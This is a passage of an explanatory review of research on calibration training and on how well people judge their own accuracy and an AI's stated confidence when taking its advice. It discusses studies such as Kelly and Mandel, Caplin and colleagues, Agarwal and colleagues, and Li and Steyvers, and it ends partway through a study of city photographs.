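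One group received performance feedback, which included a personal calibration graph and a few minutes of advice, especially about avoiding extreme probabilities. Another attended a 30-minute lecture on how to recognise the art of each period. Stone and Opel call this environmental feedback, meaning information about the subject rather than about the person's judgements. A third group spent the time on an unrelated task.

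| Training and slides | Overconfidence (points) | Discrimination index (higher is better) | Answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance feedback, hard | 18.8 → 10.6 | 0.048 → 0.039 | 56% → 58% |
| Performance feedback, easy | 4.2 → −2.2 | 0.106 → 0.116 | 73% → 75% |
| Art lecture, hard | 17.6 → 18.4 | 0.054 → 0.092 | 57% → 71% |
| Art lecture, easy | 4.1 → 11.2 | 0.109 → 0.141 | 74% → 81% |
| No training, hard | 18.8 → 16.8 | 0.055 → 0.056 | 58% → 60% |
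| No training, easy | 4.9 → 2.3 | 0.112 → 0.135 | 75% → 79% |

Performance feedback reduced overconfidence but had no clear effect on discrimination. The lecture improved discrimination but did not reduce overconfidence. Stone and Opel conclude that calibration and discrimination are separate abilities that need separate training. The hard slides were the only ones on which these two benefits were significantly larger than the changes in the untrained group. On the easy slides, the untrained group improved at discrimination, presumably through practice.

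The lecture also made students more overconfident on easy slides. Their accuracy rose by 7 percentage points to 81%, but their confidence rose by 14 points to 92%. A short course can apparently make people overestimate how well they know a subject.

Performance feedback lowered the students' confidence, which looks a lot like what happened to Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's trainees. Before the feedback, the students' average confidence (their accuracy plus their overconfidence) was 75% on hard slides and 77% on easy ones, even though their accuracy was 17 points higher on the easy ones. Afterwards it was 69% and 72%. Their confidence dropped by a similar amount on both kinds of slide, and they still barely noticed which were hard. The drop brought their confidence closer to their accuracy on the hard slides, but turned slight overconfidence into slight underconfidence on the easy ones.

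Telling people how well they discriminate doesn't seem to help either. In *The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters*, Benson and Önkal (1992) had people make 55 forecasts about football games in each of four sessions, and gave different groups different kinds of feedback. According to Stone and Opel's summary, feedback on calibration improved calibration, mostly by lowering overconfidence, while feedback on discrimination improved nothing. This makes sense, because forecasters can learn from a low discrimination score that they can't separate likely winners from likely losers, but not what to look for.

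An earlier experiment by Sharp and colleagues in 1988 found the reverse, that feedback improved discrimination but not calibration. Stone and Opel doubt that the gain was real. Participants may have started using more confidence levels because they felt evaluated, and that alone can raise a discrimination score.

### A course for intelligence analysts

These experiments used students and volunteers, few of whom give probabilities as part of their work. Kelly and Mandel tested 70 Canadian intelligence analysts before and after a commercial online course from Hubbard Decision Research. The course takes 3 to 4 hours and combines short videos with six calibration tests, after which trainees see the right answers and how their confidence compared with their accuracy.

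It also teaches two techniques. In the equivalent bet, trainees imagine choosing between winning $1,000 if their answer is right and winning $1,000 on the spin of a wheel whose odds match their stated confidence. They should raise their confidence if they would rather bet on their answer and lower it if they would rather spin the wheel. In the premortem, they assume that their answer is wrong and think of reasons why.

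The analysts took two kinds of test on the populations of large cities. In one, they said whether statements such as "New York had a larger population than Tokyo in 2020" were true or false and how confident they were. In the other, they gave a range that they were 90% sure contained a city's population. Each test had 20 questions before the course and 20 afterwards, and the researchers matched the two sets using data from an earlier experiment.

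On the ranges, the analysts started out very overconfident and improved greatly. On the true/false statements, they started out underconfident, and the course made them significantly more so. Their accuracy fell from 80% to 76%, which was not quite statistically significant. Since their underconfidence grew while their accuracy fell, their average confidence must have dropped by more than 4 points.

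Averaged over both tests, the analysts' bias fell from 21 points of overconfidence to 1 point. That average greatly overstates how well calibrated they became, because overconfidence on one test cancelled out underconfidence on the other. The average size of the error, ignoring its direction, fell only from 33 points to 19.

Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course mainly lowered the analysts' confidence and did not improve their ability to monitor it. They note that the course spends much more time on overconfidence than on underconfidence. Its tables show two degrees of overconfidence and one of underconfidence. A premortem also gives people reasons to doubt an answer even if they weren't overconfident about it.

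The ranges are an especially weak test of self-monitoring, because people can always widen them. The course sensibly advises trainees to start with extremely wide ranges and narrow them down, since most people's ranges are too narrow. In studies that Lichtenstein and colleagues reviewed, between 20% and 50% of true values fell outside ranges that should have missed only 2%. But someone who answered 18 questions with "between zero and eight billion" and the other two with "between one and two people" would hit the 90% target exactly without judging anything about the cities.

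Kelly and Mandel's other main piece of evidence is that analysts who improved on one test were no more likely to improve on the other. They argue that if the course had taught a general skill of self-monitoring, the two improvements should have been correlated. This evidence is less convincing because, with 20 questions, luck alone moves a typical person's accuracy by about 9 points, which could easily hide a real connection. The same reasoning would also count against a general drop in confidence. If some analysts had become much less confident in general and others only slightly, their changes in bias on the two tests should also have been correlated, and they weren't.

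The study also had no control group, so some of the change may have come from taking the same kind of test twice. That could explain part of the improvement on the ranges, but it doesn't obviously explain why underconfident people became more underconfident. So the opposite results on the two tests are still good evidence that the course lowered confidence whether or not it needed lowering. Most analysts took the second test within five days of finishing the course, so the study doesn't show how long the effect lasted.

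### Why a fall in overconfidence proves so little

Suppose people judge 100 answers, of which 65 are right, and are 80% confident in each. Those who then take one course become 65% confident in every answer. Those who take a different course instead average 72% confidence in the right answers and 52% in the wrong ones.

Average confidence is 65% after both courses, so overconfidence has fallen from 15 points to zero. The courses would look equally successful in a study that reported only overconfidence. But only people who took the second course would, like User B, have some idea which answers to check.

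The difference matters even more when accuracy changes. Say the 100 answers came from an AI, and a new version gets 90 right. People who took the first course and stay at 65% confidence would then be 25 points underconfident. Those who took the second should become more confident without further training, because they would find fewer answers doubtful.

Most experiments on calibration start with overconfident people, so almost anything that lowers confidence will look like an improvement. Kelly and Mandel discovered this problem by luck. They tested analysts on both ranges and true/false statements because the course used both, and did not expect them to be underconfident on the true/false statements. The course would have looked highly effective if they had tested only ranges, and harmful if they had tested only true/false statements.

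A better study would include questions on which people are underconfident, or at least report discrimination, meaning how well people's confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones. It would also compare the course with simply telling people to take ten points off every confidence estimate. If the course does no better than that, people haven't learned much about judging their own answers.

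### Thinking of reasons to be wrong

Some evidence suggests that people can improve by changing how they think about each question. Koriat and colleagues asked 73 volunteers to answer ten questions in the usual way, then another ten after writing down every reason they could find for and against each possible answer. Among the 68 who followed the instructions, overconfidence fell from 9.1 points to 2.8 without any feedback.

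About a third of that fall in overconfidence came from lower confidence, which went from 72% to 70%, and the rest came from higher accuracy, which rose from 63% to 67%. The participants' discrimination score also doubled. These changes suggest better judgement much more strongly than a drop in confidence alone would, but neither the rise in accuracy nor that in discrimination was statistically significant.

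In a second experiment with 200 people, Koriat and colleagues tested which reasons mattered. Writing down one reason in favour of the chosen answer had no effect, probably because people look for such reasons anyway. Writing down one reason against it improved calibration, though the fall in overconfidence, from 7.4 points to 5.2, was small and not significant. People found this hard, and the researchers excluded 11 of the 66 people in that group for writing only or mostly supporting reasons.

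Asking people why they might be wrong could also just signal that they should be less confident. Beyth-Marom and Lichtenstein tried to rule this out in an experiment described by Perceptronics. Some people judged a single possible answer, while others also saw a second one, which should prompt them to consider alternatives without suggesting that they doubt themselves. The second group was less overconfident and better calibrated. But in the same experiment, asking people for reasons for and against their answers did not help.

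Broader courses in metacognition, which teach people to reflect, question themselves and watch for biases, have had equally mixed results. Kelly and Mandel cite some studies in which these courses improved calibration and others that found little improvement. In one study that found an improvement, Nietfeld and colleagues (2006) combined the course with performance feedback. Reflection may therefore work better when people can also see how far off they were.

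### Forecasters

Quiz results seem to apply to predictions too, even though nobody can look up the answer to a question about next month. Perceptronics reports three experiments in which people predicted elections, sports results and other events, and their confidence followed almost the same pattern as on general knowledge questions of similar difficulty.

Training seems to help forecasters in a similar way. In a 2017 study by Moore and colleagues that Kelly and Mandel cite, a training programme that included performance feedback was associated with better calibration among geopolitical forecasters, because they became less overconfident. Either better monitoring or lower confidence across the board would reduce overconfidence, so we can't tell from this result alone which one the forecasters learned.

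The Good Judgment Project, which ran geopolitical forecasting tournaments, also tested brief training tutorials. *Developing expert political judgment* says more intensive training could probably achieve at least as much, because the tutorials were short and the forecasting questions varied widely. This may be right, but more training doesn't always bring more improvement. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's trainees learned almost nothing from their last ten rounds of feedback. The tutorials also taught several things at once, and the researchers hadn't yet established which of them helped with which kinds of question.

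Weather forecasters are the best-known example of good calibration, and they mostly learned it on the job. W. Ernest Cooke, the government astronomer of Western Australia, proposed attaching a number to each forecast in 1906. When Lichtenstein and colleagues reviewed the research in 1976, many forecasters had been giving probabilities every day for several years and were quite well calibrated, unlike most other people in the review.

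Weather forecasters are probably well calibrated because of the feedback they get. A forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain finds out the next day whether it rained, the result is rarely in dispute, and the same kind of question comes up repeatedly. After a few hundred forecasts, the forecaster can easily count how often it rained on the 70% days. Kelly and Mandel also list racetrack bettors and experienced bridge players as well calibrated, and both groups get prompt feedback on their judgements.

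Intelligence analysts are in a much worse position. Kelly and Mandel write that analysts get little timely or thorough feedback on their performance, if any. Pressure from above can also distort what they report. Earlier research by Mandel and Barnes on more than 2,000 intelligence forecasts found that analysts were underconfident. Related work found that this was most pronounced where they were likely to face the most accountability. Some of the underconfidence may have been a way to avoid blame, which a course on self-knowledge wouldn't fix.

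The evidence that feedback causes forecasters' skill is still indirect, because nobody randomly assigned people to become meteorologists. Lichtenstein and colleagues thought experience could reasonably explain why rain forecasts were well calibrated. For forecasts of quantities such as tomorrow's highest temperature, they said it was unclear whether training, experience, special instructions or the quantities themselves explained the calibration. The reviews that Perceptronics summarises found that knowing a field well did not guarantee good confidence judgements, and that experts also needed training or procedures aimed at judgement itself.

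## Does knowing one's own limits lead to better use of AI advice?

Knowing one's own limits helps somewhat, mostly by making people less likely to reject correct advice. People who judge their own accuracy well gain more from working with an AI than equally able people who don't. There is much less evidence that self-knowledge stops people from accepting wrong advice.

### Comparing yourself with the AI

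When you and an AI disagree, choosing the answer that is more likely to be right requires estimating both how good the AI is and how good you are. A mistake about either can lead you to the wrong choice.

Suppose you answer 100 true/false questions. You know the answers to 20 and guess the other 80, so you get about 60 right. An AI gets 75% right on both kinds of question, and you know that it does. You will disagree with it on about 45 questions, and it will be right on 30 of those. Your final score depends on what you believe about yourself:

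| What you believe | What you do when you disagree | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| You are right 85% of the time | Keep your answer | 60 |
| You are right 70% of the time | Take the AI's answer | 75 |
| You are right 60% of the time | Take the AI's answer | 75 |
| You are right on a particular 20 and guessing on the rest | Keep your answer on those 20, take the AI's on the rest | 80 |

In the first row, you judge the AI perfectly but lose 15 right answers because you overestimate yourself. In the second, you are still overconfident by 10 points, but you lose nothing because your estimate of 70% is below the AI's 75%. Misjudging yourself only does harm if it makes you wrong about whether you or the AI is more accurate. Underconfidence can also do this. Someone who is right 85% of the time but believes the figure is 70% would follow this AI and lose 10 right answers.

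The last row requires discrimination. If you only know that you are right 60% of the time overall, you will follow the AI on every question, including the five where you know the answer and the AI is wrong. Performance feedback might move you from the first row to the third, but the experiments on calibration training give little reason to think it would move you to the fourth.

### Who gains the most from AI?

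In *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024) measured ability and calibration separately in 732 people. Participants looked at 160 photographs of faces and estimated the probability that each person was over 21. Of these participants, 493 also saw an AI's estimate for half the photographs. The AI was an image model published in 2018, not a chatbot. The researchers told this group that the AI was better than the average person but worse than the best, and that its probabilities were calibrated.

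Without the AI, people judged about 65% of the faces correctly and were overconfident by 10.6 percentage points on average. The AI raised their accuracy by 6.9 points, but 68% of the people who had it would have done better by just copying its answers.

Among equally able people, those who were one standard deviation better calibrated gained about 1.4 points more from the AI, or a fifth of the average gain. People who were bad at the task and knew it gained the most, at nearly 10 points. The same estimates imply a gain of less than 3 points for people who were good at the task but misjudged how good they were.

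Caplin and colleagues compared different people, so their result doesn't show that training someone's calibration would produce the same gain. It is also hard to separate the effect of better calibration from that of lower confidence. About 80% of participants were overconfident, so being better calibrated mostly meant being less confident, and less confident people presumably defer more. Deferring worked well with this AI, which was more accurate than 94% of people working alone. Less confident participants did better than more confident ones when the AI was right, but worse when it was wrong.

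The researchers also simulated what would happen if everyone were perfectly calibrated. Without AI, the gap in accuracy between people at the 25th and 75th percentiles was 5.8 points. AI reduced the gap to 3.9 points, and in the simulation perfect calibration reduced it further, to 2.3, because the least able participants also tended to be the worst calibrated. The simulation assumes that better calibration keeps helping until it is perfect, which nobody has tested.

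Caplin and colleagues leave open whether people can learn this kind of calibration for working with AI, but they are optimistic because training has improved calibration elsewhere. One study they cite, Haddara and Rahnev (2022), is less encouraging. According to its title, feedback led to a "reduction in bias but no change in sensitivity", the same pattern as in the older quiz experiments.

### Too little trust in the AI, or too much in oneself?

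Someone who rejects good AI advice may be underrating the AI or overrating their own information. The difference matters for training, but you can't detect it just by watching what people do.

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky tried to separate the two in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025, revised August 2026). In their first experiment, 1,501 people each judged whether 30 statements based on Wikipedia were true. Participants saw a probability from GPT-4o, which the researchers had calibrated, and could search the web. They learned the right answer after each statement.

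Participants judged 73.5% of the statements correctly, almost exactly what they would have scored by copying the AI (73.3%). They did better than the AI when it was unsure, and were right 62% of the time when it gave a statement a 50% chance of being true. But when the AI was fairly confident, giving a probability below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better to follow it.

They were also far too sure of themselves. 29% of the statements they called definitely false were true. They were this overconfident across the experiment even though they kept finding out which answers were wrong, so outcome feedback was evidently not enough to correct it.

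In a second experiment, people judged some statements with the AI's probability estimate and others without it. Agarwal and colleagues used the difference to estimate how good people's own information was and how heavily they relied on that information. Correcting people's overconfidence in their own information would have raised their accuracy by 1.7 points, compared with only 0.1 points for correcting their neglect of the AI.

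In an earlier study, which Agarwal and Moehring published with other colleagues in 2023, radiologists gave the AI too little weight but did not overrate their own readings. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs are open to advice but overrate themselves.

Both can lead to the same mistake. Suppose true and false statements are equally common, the AI gives a statement a 75% chance of being true, and your own independent information puts the chance at 30%. Multiplying the odds, 3 to 1 and 3 to 7, gives 9 to 7, or 56%, so the statement is slightly more likely to be true than false. Giving a source a weight other than 1 means raising its odds to that power before multiplying. The weights in the table are the researchers' estimates for each group.

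| | Weight on own information | Weight on the AI | Resulting chance of being true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 1 | 56% |
| Fact-checking participants | 1.6 | 0.8 | 38% |
| Radiologists | 0.87 | 0.26 | 39% |

Someone who weighted their own information and the AI's as either group did would call the statement false. Teaching the fact-checkers the limits of their own knowledge could help them, but the radiologists already gave their own information slightly too little weight. They needed to learn how much weight to give the AI's.

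The evidence for this split is weaker than the evidence that people underused the AI. Agarwal and colleagues did not plan the analysis in advance, and it assumes that all participants combine information in the same way. The two groups also did very different tasks, so professional status may not explain the split.

### Training people's confidence in themselves

*Are You Really Sure?* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2024) is the closest test of the whole idea. Participants read a short profile of a person, with details such as age, occupation and working hours, and guessed whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. The AI was a simple statistical model.

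The first experiment involved no training. Among 94 people, those with a higher expected calibration error (ECE) were more likely to reject right advice (correlation of 0.40) and to accept wrong advice (0.34).

In the second experiment, 241 people worked without an AI. The researchers tested three ways of improving participants' confidence judgements against a group that received no training. One group had to say which details pointed to the opposite answer and why their own answer might be wrong. Another could bet up to 10 coins on each answer. The third started with 20 practice predictions, with feedback after each one and a personal calibration curve at the end.

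Considering the opposite and getting feedback both lowered expected calibration error (ECE), but betting didn't. Ma and colleagues suspect that the stakes were too low, which seems likely, since 10 coins were worth 5 cents. People found considering the opposite mentally demanding. The untrained group had the worst calibration but rated their own confidence as more appropriate than either of the improved groups did, so people who need this training may not realise it.

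After each practice prediction, the feedback labeled people overconfident if they had been confident and wrong, and underconfident if they had been unsure and right. But a single answer can't show that someone is overconfident, because even well-calibrated people are sometimes confident and wrong. The calibration curve at the end was more informative.

In the third experiment, 117 people worked with the AI and saw its confidence in each answer. About half of them got the feedback training first. Their expected calibration error (ECE) was lower than the untrained group's, and when they disagreed with the AI, they more often chose the answer with the higher confidence. They rejected correct advice less often and made more accurate decisions, but they accepted wrong advice about as often as the untrained group.

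Ma and colleagues chose questions on which the AI was right 90% of the time when it was confident and 60% of the time when it was not. If you are 55% sure of your answer and the AI is 60% sure of a different one, switching is the better choice, but you will still be wrong 40% of the time. Their framework also treats confidently wrong AI answers as a separate cause of bad decisions, which knowing yourself better does not fix.

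It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from better self-knowledge. The training showed people 20 extra profiles with the right answers, so they may have learned something about incomes. In the second experiment, all three methods made people more accurate when they answered without AI, including betting, which did not improve their calibration. Ma and colleagues also counted any wrong final answer as under-reliance if the AI was right, so people who knew more about incomes would have scored better. A fairer comparison group would have seen the same 20 profiles and answers but received no feedback on their confidence.

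### When learning your own ability backfires

Training can also make some people worse at using AI. In *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023), 249 people answered two sets of six difficult logic questions. After answering each one, they saw the AI's advice and could change their answer. The AI was right on four questions in each set. After each set, participants estimated how many they had got right.

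Between the two sets, some participants took a four-question tutorial that showed them the right answers and explained why their wrong answers were wrong. The others answered the same four questions without feedback.

People who overestimated their scores relied less on the AI. The tutorial made people's estimates of their own scores more accurate, and those who had overestimated themselves then used the advice better. But those who had underestimated themselves used it significantly worse, and their scores fell, even though they now judged themselves more accurately. The overall improvement in people's use of the advice was not statistically significant.

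He and colleagues suggest that learning how well they had done may have made these people feel superior to the AI. The tutorial may also have made the AI look worse than it was, because the AI got only two of the four questions right. Someone who gets 60% of such questions right but believes they get 50% has no reason to overrule an AI that is right 67% of the time, and learning their true score doesn't give them one. Underestimating themselves therefore did these people no harm, and correcting the underestimate helps only if they also judge the AI correctly.

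Luck may explain part of the pattern. With only six questions, some people who seemed to underestimate themselves had probably just guessed well. Lucky guessers tend to do worse the next time and unlucky ones tend to do better, with or without a tutorial. So the change in each group only counts as an effect of the tutorial if it was larger than the change among similar people who didn't get one.

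### Asking a chatbot for a plan

In all these experiments the AI gave a single answer or probability, but a chatbot may produce a page of text that the user can keep in part and change in part. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) asked 200 people to plan four events, such as a camping trip and a dinner party, and offered them a plan by GPT-4 for each.

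People asked for the AI's plan for 81% of the events. They asked more often when they were confident in the AI and less often when they were confident in themselves. That is roughly how they should decide if both kinds of confidence are justified.

But they rarely checked what they got. The researchers had secretly deleted an important step from each AI plan. Only 15% of the plans that people wrote after asking for advice contained that step, compared with 30% of those they wrote without it. More than half of the plans written with advice were over 80% similar to the AI's text. They were still more complete overall, covering 55% of the steps in a model answer against 27%. (GPT-4 also did the scoring, so these figures are only as reliable as its judgement.)

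People who ask for help may be worse planners to begin with, so Colombatto and colleagues ran a second experiment with 300 people and randomly chose who saw the AI's plans. This time they deleted three steps from each plan. People who saw the AI's plans included 18% of the deleted steps, compared with 25% for people who didn't. More self-confident people included more of these steps, but the AI's omissions didn't harm them significantly less than others. People who know that an AI plans better than they do have a good reason to ask for its plan, but they still won't know from this what the plan has left out.

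Using an AI may in turn change how people judge themselves, as the overestimated scores on AI-assisted logic problems suggested. Colombatto and colleagues conclude that seeing the advice raised people's confidence in both the AI and themselves. Their evidence is fairly clear for confidence in the AI but weak for self-confidence. After the task, average self-confidence was the same whether or not people had seen the AI's plan. Among those who had seen it, self-confidence before the task was less closely related to self-confidence after it, which could mean that unsure people became more confident and confident people less so. Neither kind of confidence was detectably different when people later planned another event without AI.

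### How much could training in self-knowledge achieve?

In the fact-checking experiments, participants misjudged about 27% of the statements, and removing their overconfidence would have prevented only roughly one in sixteen of those errors. Even the best combination of their knowledge and GPT-4o's would have left about 25% of the statements misjudged.

Overconfident people can lose more accuracy when the AI is better. Agarwal and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol with web access gets 86.4% of the statements right on its own, and they estimate that people who see its probabilities would get only 83.0%. This assumes that people would respond to a given probability from the newer model as they did to one from GPT-4o. Knowing their own limits might prevent this drop, but so would a simple rule to follow this AI whenever it is confident, which is much easier to teach.

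A course would also have to treat overconfident and underconfident people differently. If it lowers everyone's confidence, as the course for intelligence analysts seemed to, it should help overconfident people accept more correct advice. But underconfident people already defer too readily and would probably accept even more wrong advice.

The larger limitation is that Caplin, Agarwal and Ma and their colleagues all gave participants a calibrated figure for how likely the AI was to be right, so participants mainly had to estimate their own accuracy. Chatbot users seldom get such a figure. In a study by Marcoccia and colleagues, people answering film questions were realistic about their own performance without AI but badly overconfident with it. Teaching them about their own limits would have corrected almost nothing, because they lacked a realistic estimate of the AI.

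## Can people learn by practice how much an AI's stated confidence is worth?

People can learn within minutes how much an AI's stated confidence is worth if the confidence figures sharply separate right answers from wrong ones and people see the correct answer every time. When the figures are only about ten points too high or too low, people rarely notice without help. Telling them about the problem can make them warier of the AI without making their decisions more accurate.

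Many models are overconfident, so users of real systems often can't take an AI's confidence figures at face value the way participants could in most of the experiments on self-knowledge.

### Fifty judgements about coloured dots

Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, ran an online experiment with 200 people that took about nine minutes. On each of 50 trials, participants watched coloured dots move for one second. They then saw which colour the AI had picked as the most common and its stated confidence, to the nearest 10%. They judged whether the AI was correct, immediately found out whether their judgement was right, and earned a cent if it was.

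There were equal numbers of dots of each colour, so watching them closely didn't help. Only the AI's stated confidence was informative, and participants had to work out for themselves what it meant. The AI counted as right half the time, so participants would score about 50% by either accepting or rejecting every answer.

Each participant worked with one of four AIs. The standard AI had higher confidence in its right answers than in its wrong ones. Li and Steyvers shifted all the figures up to make an overconfident AI and down to make an underconfident one. For the reversed AI, they swapped the figures, so that high confidence went with wrong answers. Their published settings imply that the AIs were right about this often at each level of confidence:

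| Stated confidence | Standard | Overconfident | Underconfident | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | under 1% | under 1% | 5% | over 99% |
| 30% | under 1% | under 1% | 74% | over 99% |
| 40% | 4% | under 1% | 99% | 96% |
| 50% | 50% | under 1% | over 99% | 50% |
| 60% | 96% | 1% | over 99% | 4% |
| 70% | over 99% | 26% | over 99% | under 1% |
| 80% | over 99% | 95% | over 99% | under 1% |

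None of these AIs is well calibrated in the usual sense. Even the standard one is right 96% of the time at a stated confidence of 60%. So participants only had to find a cut-off and accept every answer above it, without learning how often answers at 60% or 80% confidence were right. The best cut-off was 50% for the standard AI, about 75% for the overconfident one and about 25% for the underconfident one. With the reversed AI, they had to accept the answers below 50%. A person who always used the right rule would judge 97% of the answers correctly.

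Participants got much better at this:

| AI | Judged correctly, trials 1–10 | Judged correctly, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

Participants got better at telling the AI's right answers from its wrong ones, and did not just become more suspicious. With the standard AI, acceptance of wrong answers fell from 48% to 18%, while acceptance of right answers rose from 72% to 90%. With the overconfident AI, acceptance of wrong answers fell from 62% to 19%, and by the end people accepted 92% of the right ones. Most people who took the older calibration courses did not learn to tell right answers from wrong ones, but these participants did so only by reading the AI's stated confidence, which revealed whether an answer was right.

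### A model of how people learn

Li and Steyvers also built a mathematical model of the learning. It assumes that people convert the AI's stated confidence, c, into their own estimate of how likely the AI is to be right, v:

log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c / (1 − c))

The formula works with log-odds, the logarithm of the odds of being right. A probability of 50% has log-odds of zero, so at a stated confidence of 50% only b matters. Li and Steyvers call b baseline trust. The other term, w, measures how sensitive the person is to the AI's stated confidence. Someone with b = 0 and w = 1 takes every stated confidence at face value. If w is 0, the person ignores the AI's stated confidence, and if w is negative, they trust the AI less when its confidence is higher.

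The model's estimates of people's starting values are about 0.60 for b and 0.69 for w. These values mean that people initially expected an AI with a stated confidence of 50% to be right about 65% of the time, and expected accuracy to rise with stated confidence.

After each trial, people compare what they expected with what happened. The prediction error is g − v, where g is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong. Both terms then move in proportion to that error:

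new b = b + α × (g − v)

new w = w + α × (g − v) × log(c / (1 − c))

In the Rescorla–Wagner rule, which comes from research on Pavlovian conditioning, the learning rate, α, sets how far one surprise shifts a person's beliefs.

Suppose a new user sees an answer with a stated confidence of 80%. The log-odds of 80% are 1.386, so the user's estimate in log-odds is 0.60 + 0.69 × 1.386 = 1.56, which is a probability of about 0.83. The AI turns out to be wrong, so the prediction error is −0.83. With an illustrative learning rate of 0.18 for both terms:

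- b falls to 0.60 − 0.18 × 0.83 = 0.45.
- w falls to 0.69 − 0.18 × 0.83 × 1.386 = 0.48.
- The next time the stated confidence is 80%, the user's estimate is about 0.75.

If the AI had been right, the prediction error would have been only 0.17, and the estimate would have risen from 0.83 to 0.84. One confident mistake therefore lowers trust by as much as several right answers raise it, simply because the user expected the AI to be right.

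The learning rates that Li and Steyvers estimated from the data differ between b and w, and also depend on whether the AI was right. In the overconfident condition, a wrong answer changed baseline trust a lot (a rate of 0.46) and sensitivity very little (0.05). The same mistake then teaches a different lesson:

| Stated confidence | Estimate before the mistake | After, both rates 0.18 | After, rates from the overconfident condition |
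|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 41% | 45% | 34% |
| 50% | 65% | 61% | 55% |
| 80% | 83% | 75% | 75% |

With equal rates, the user partly concludes that the AI's confidence is less informative than it seemed, and trusts its least confident answers slightly more. With the rates from the overconfident condition, the user concludes that the AI is less accurate than it seemed at every level of confidence. The second conclusion is much closer to the truth, because the overconfident AI's stated confidence was too high but still informative.

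Over the 50 trials, baseline trust fell from 0.62 to −1.9 with the overconfident AI and rose from 0.57 to 2.5 with the underconfident one. Sensitivity to the AI's stated confidence rose to between 2.7 and 2.9 with the standard, overconfident and underconfident AIs. These values imply that people using the overconfident AI ended up with a cut-off of roughly 66% stated confidence for accepting its answers. They had moved most of the way to the best cut-off, but still accepted too many doubtful answers.

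Li and Steyvers conclude that people give the most weight to the most informative outcomes. Baseline trust moved more after wrong answers with the overconfident AI, and more after right answers with the underconfident one. Their conclusion may overstate how strategic people were. Participants couldn't have known at the start which AI they had, yet the model gives each person fixed learning rates for the whole session. The rates may partly reflect the level of trust each group had to reach by the end.

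### When high confidence means a wrong answer

The reversed AI was much harder to learn. People judged only 42% of its answers correctly at first, worse than if they had tossed a coin, because they believed the figures. The later average of 69% hides a split between people who worked out the trick and people who didn't. Li and Steyvers classed anyone who got no more than 60% right on the last 20 trials as a non-learner. In the reversed condition 44% of people were non-learners, compared with less than 15% in each of the others. (Twenty trials are few for sorting individuals. A person who guessed every time would still have about a 13% chance of passing.)

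According to the model, the non-learners' average sensitivity at the end was 0.01, which means they treated the confidence figures as noise. The learners reached −2.15. So the non-learners had stopped assuming that high confidence was a good sign, but they never came to see it as a bad one.

In the model, the difference comes from learning rates. When the AI was wrong, learners updated their sensitivity at a rate of 0.50 and non-learners at 0.015. But Li and Steyvers estimated those rates from the same judgements they used to sort people into the two groups, so the rates are more a description of who learned than an explanation of why.

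An AI with perfectly reversed confidence is unlikely outside a laboratory. A milder version is easier to imagine, such as a chatbot that hedges on familiar topics and sounds confident on obscure ones. The result suggests that many people would be slow to notice this.

### How far does this go beyond dots?

The experiment made learning unusually easy. Participants found out whether they were right within seconds of each judgement, whereas chatbot users may never find out that an answer was wrong. The session was short, and nobody tested whether participants remembered what they had learned a week later or could use it with another AI. Li and Steyvers acknowledge these limits, and also that participants couldn't check the AI's answers themselves.

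When an AI is right half the time, users see plenty of errors to learn from, and they do badly if they ignore its stated confidence. When an AI is right 90% of the time, a user who accepts every answer scores 90% and sees only one error in ten answers, so the user has less to gain from studying the confidence figures and fewer errors to learn from.

The evidence that practice improves calibration is weaker than the evidence that it improves accuracy. Li and Steyvers report that ECE fell in all four conditions, but participants never gave a probability, so the researchers used the share of answers that participants judged correct at each level of stated confidence. With an ordinary AI, this measure could be badly misleading. If the AI is right 80% of the time at some level, the best policy is to accept all those answers, and the measure would then record a perceived accuracy of 100% and an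 error of 20 points. The problem is smaller here because these AIs were almost always right or almost always wrong at most levels. A fall in ECE measured this way is mostly the same finding as the improvement in the accuracy of people's judgements.

### Five confident mistakes

Each of the four AIs also behaved the same way for all 50 trials. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) studied what happens when an AI's confidence misleads people for a while and then becomes reliable again. Participants saw 60 answers from a simulated question-answering system, each with a confidence figure. They judged whether each answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their judgement, and then found out whether they were correct. The questions had fictional premises, so nobody could know the answers or look them up.

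One group saw reliable confidence figures throughout. They soon bet more, and over the last 20 questions they correctly judged 92% of the answers. Given the simulation's settings, the best possible rule would average about 91%, so they had almost nothing left to learn.

Other participants saw ten reliable confidence figures, then five wrong answers with a stated confidence of 70% or more, and then reliable figures again. Over the last 20 questions, they judged 90% of the answers correctly, and their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones had almost fully recovered. But they were still less willing to act on their judgments, betting 5.3 cents on average, compared with 6.8 cents in the group that saw no such mistakes. From the 19th question on, they earned an average of 158 cents, compared with 207 in that group.

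Dhuliawala and colleagues also tested the opposite error, in which the AI gave five right answers with a stated confidence of 40% or less. These answers reduced people's bets by less than the confident mistakes did.

The slow recovery fits the worked example above, in which a mistake at 80% confidence lowered the user's estimate by about seven points and a correct answer raised it by about one. Learning from prediction errors works well when the AI behaves consistently, but a short run of unusual mistakes can leave people too cautious for a long time.

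### An AI that is ten points too confident

Practice looks less promising in two experiments with photographs of American cities. In each, 126 people tried to tell whether photos showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. They chose a city, saw the AI's choice and its confidence, and then made a final choice. The AI got 70% of the photos right in every group, but its average confidence was 60% in the underconfident group, 70% in the well-calibrated group and 80% in the overconfident group. A gap of ten points is realistic, since even the best calibrated model in the MMMU-Pro comparison was off by about that much.

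In the first experiment, participants practised on ten photos without learning the right answers. Afterwards they struggled to say whether their AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, and they tended to assume that its stated confidence was accurate. On the 30 test photos, the overconfident AI led people to accept more wrong answers, and the underconfident one led them to pass up more right answers.

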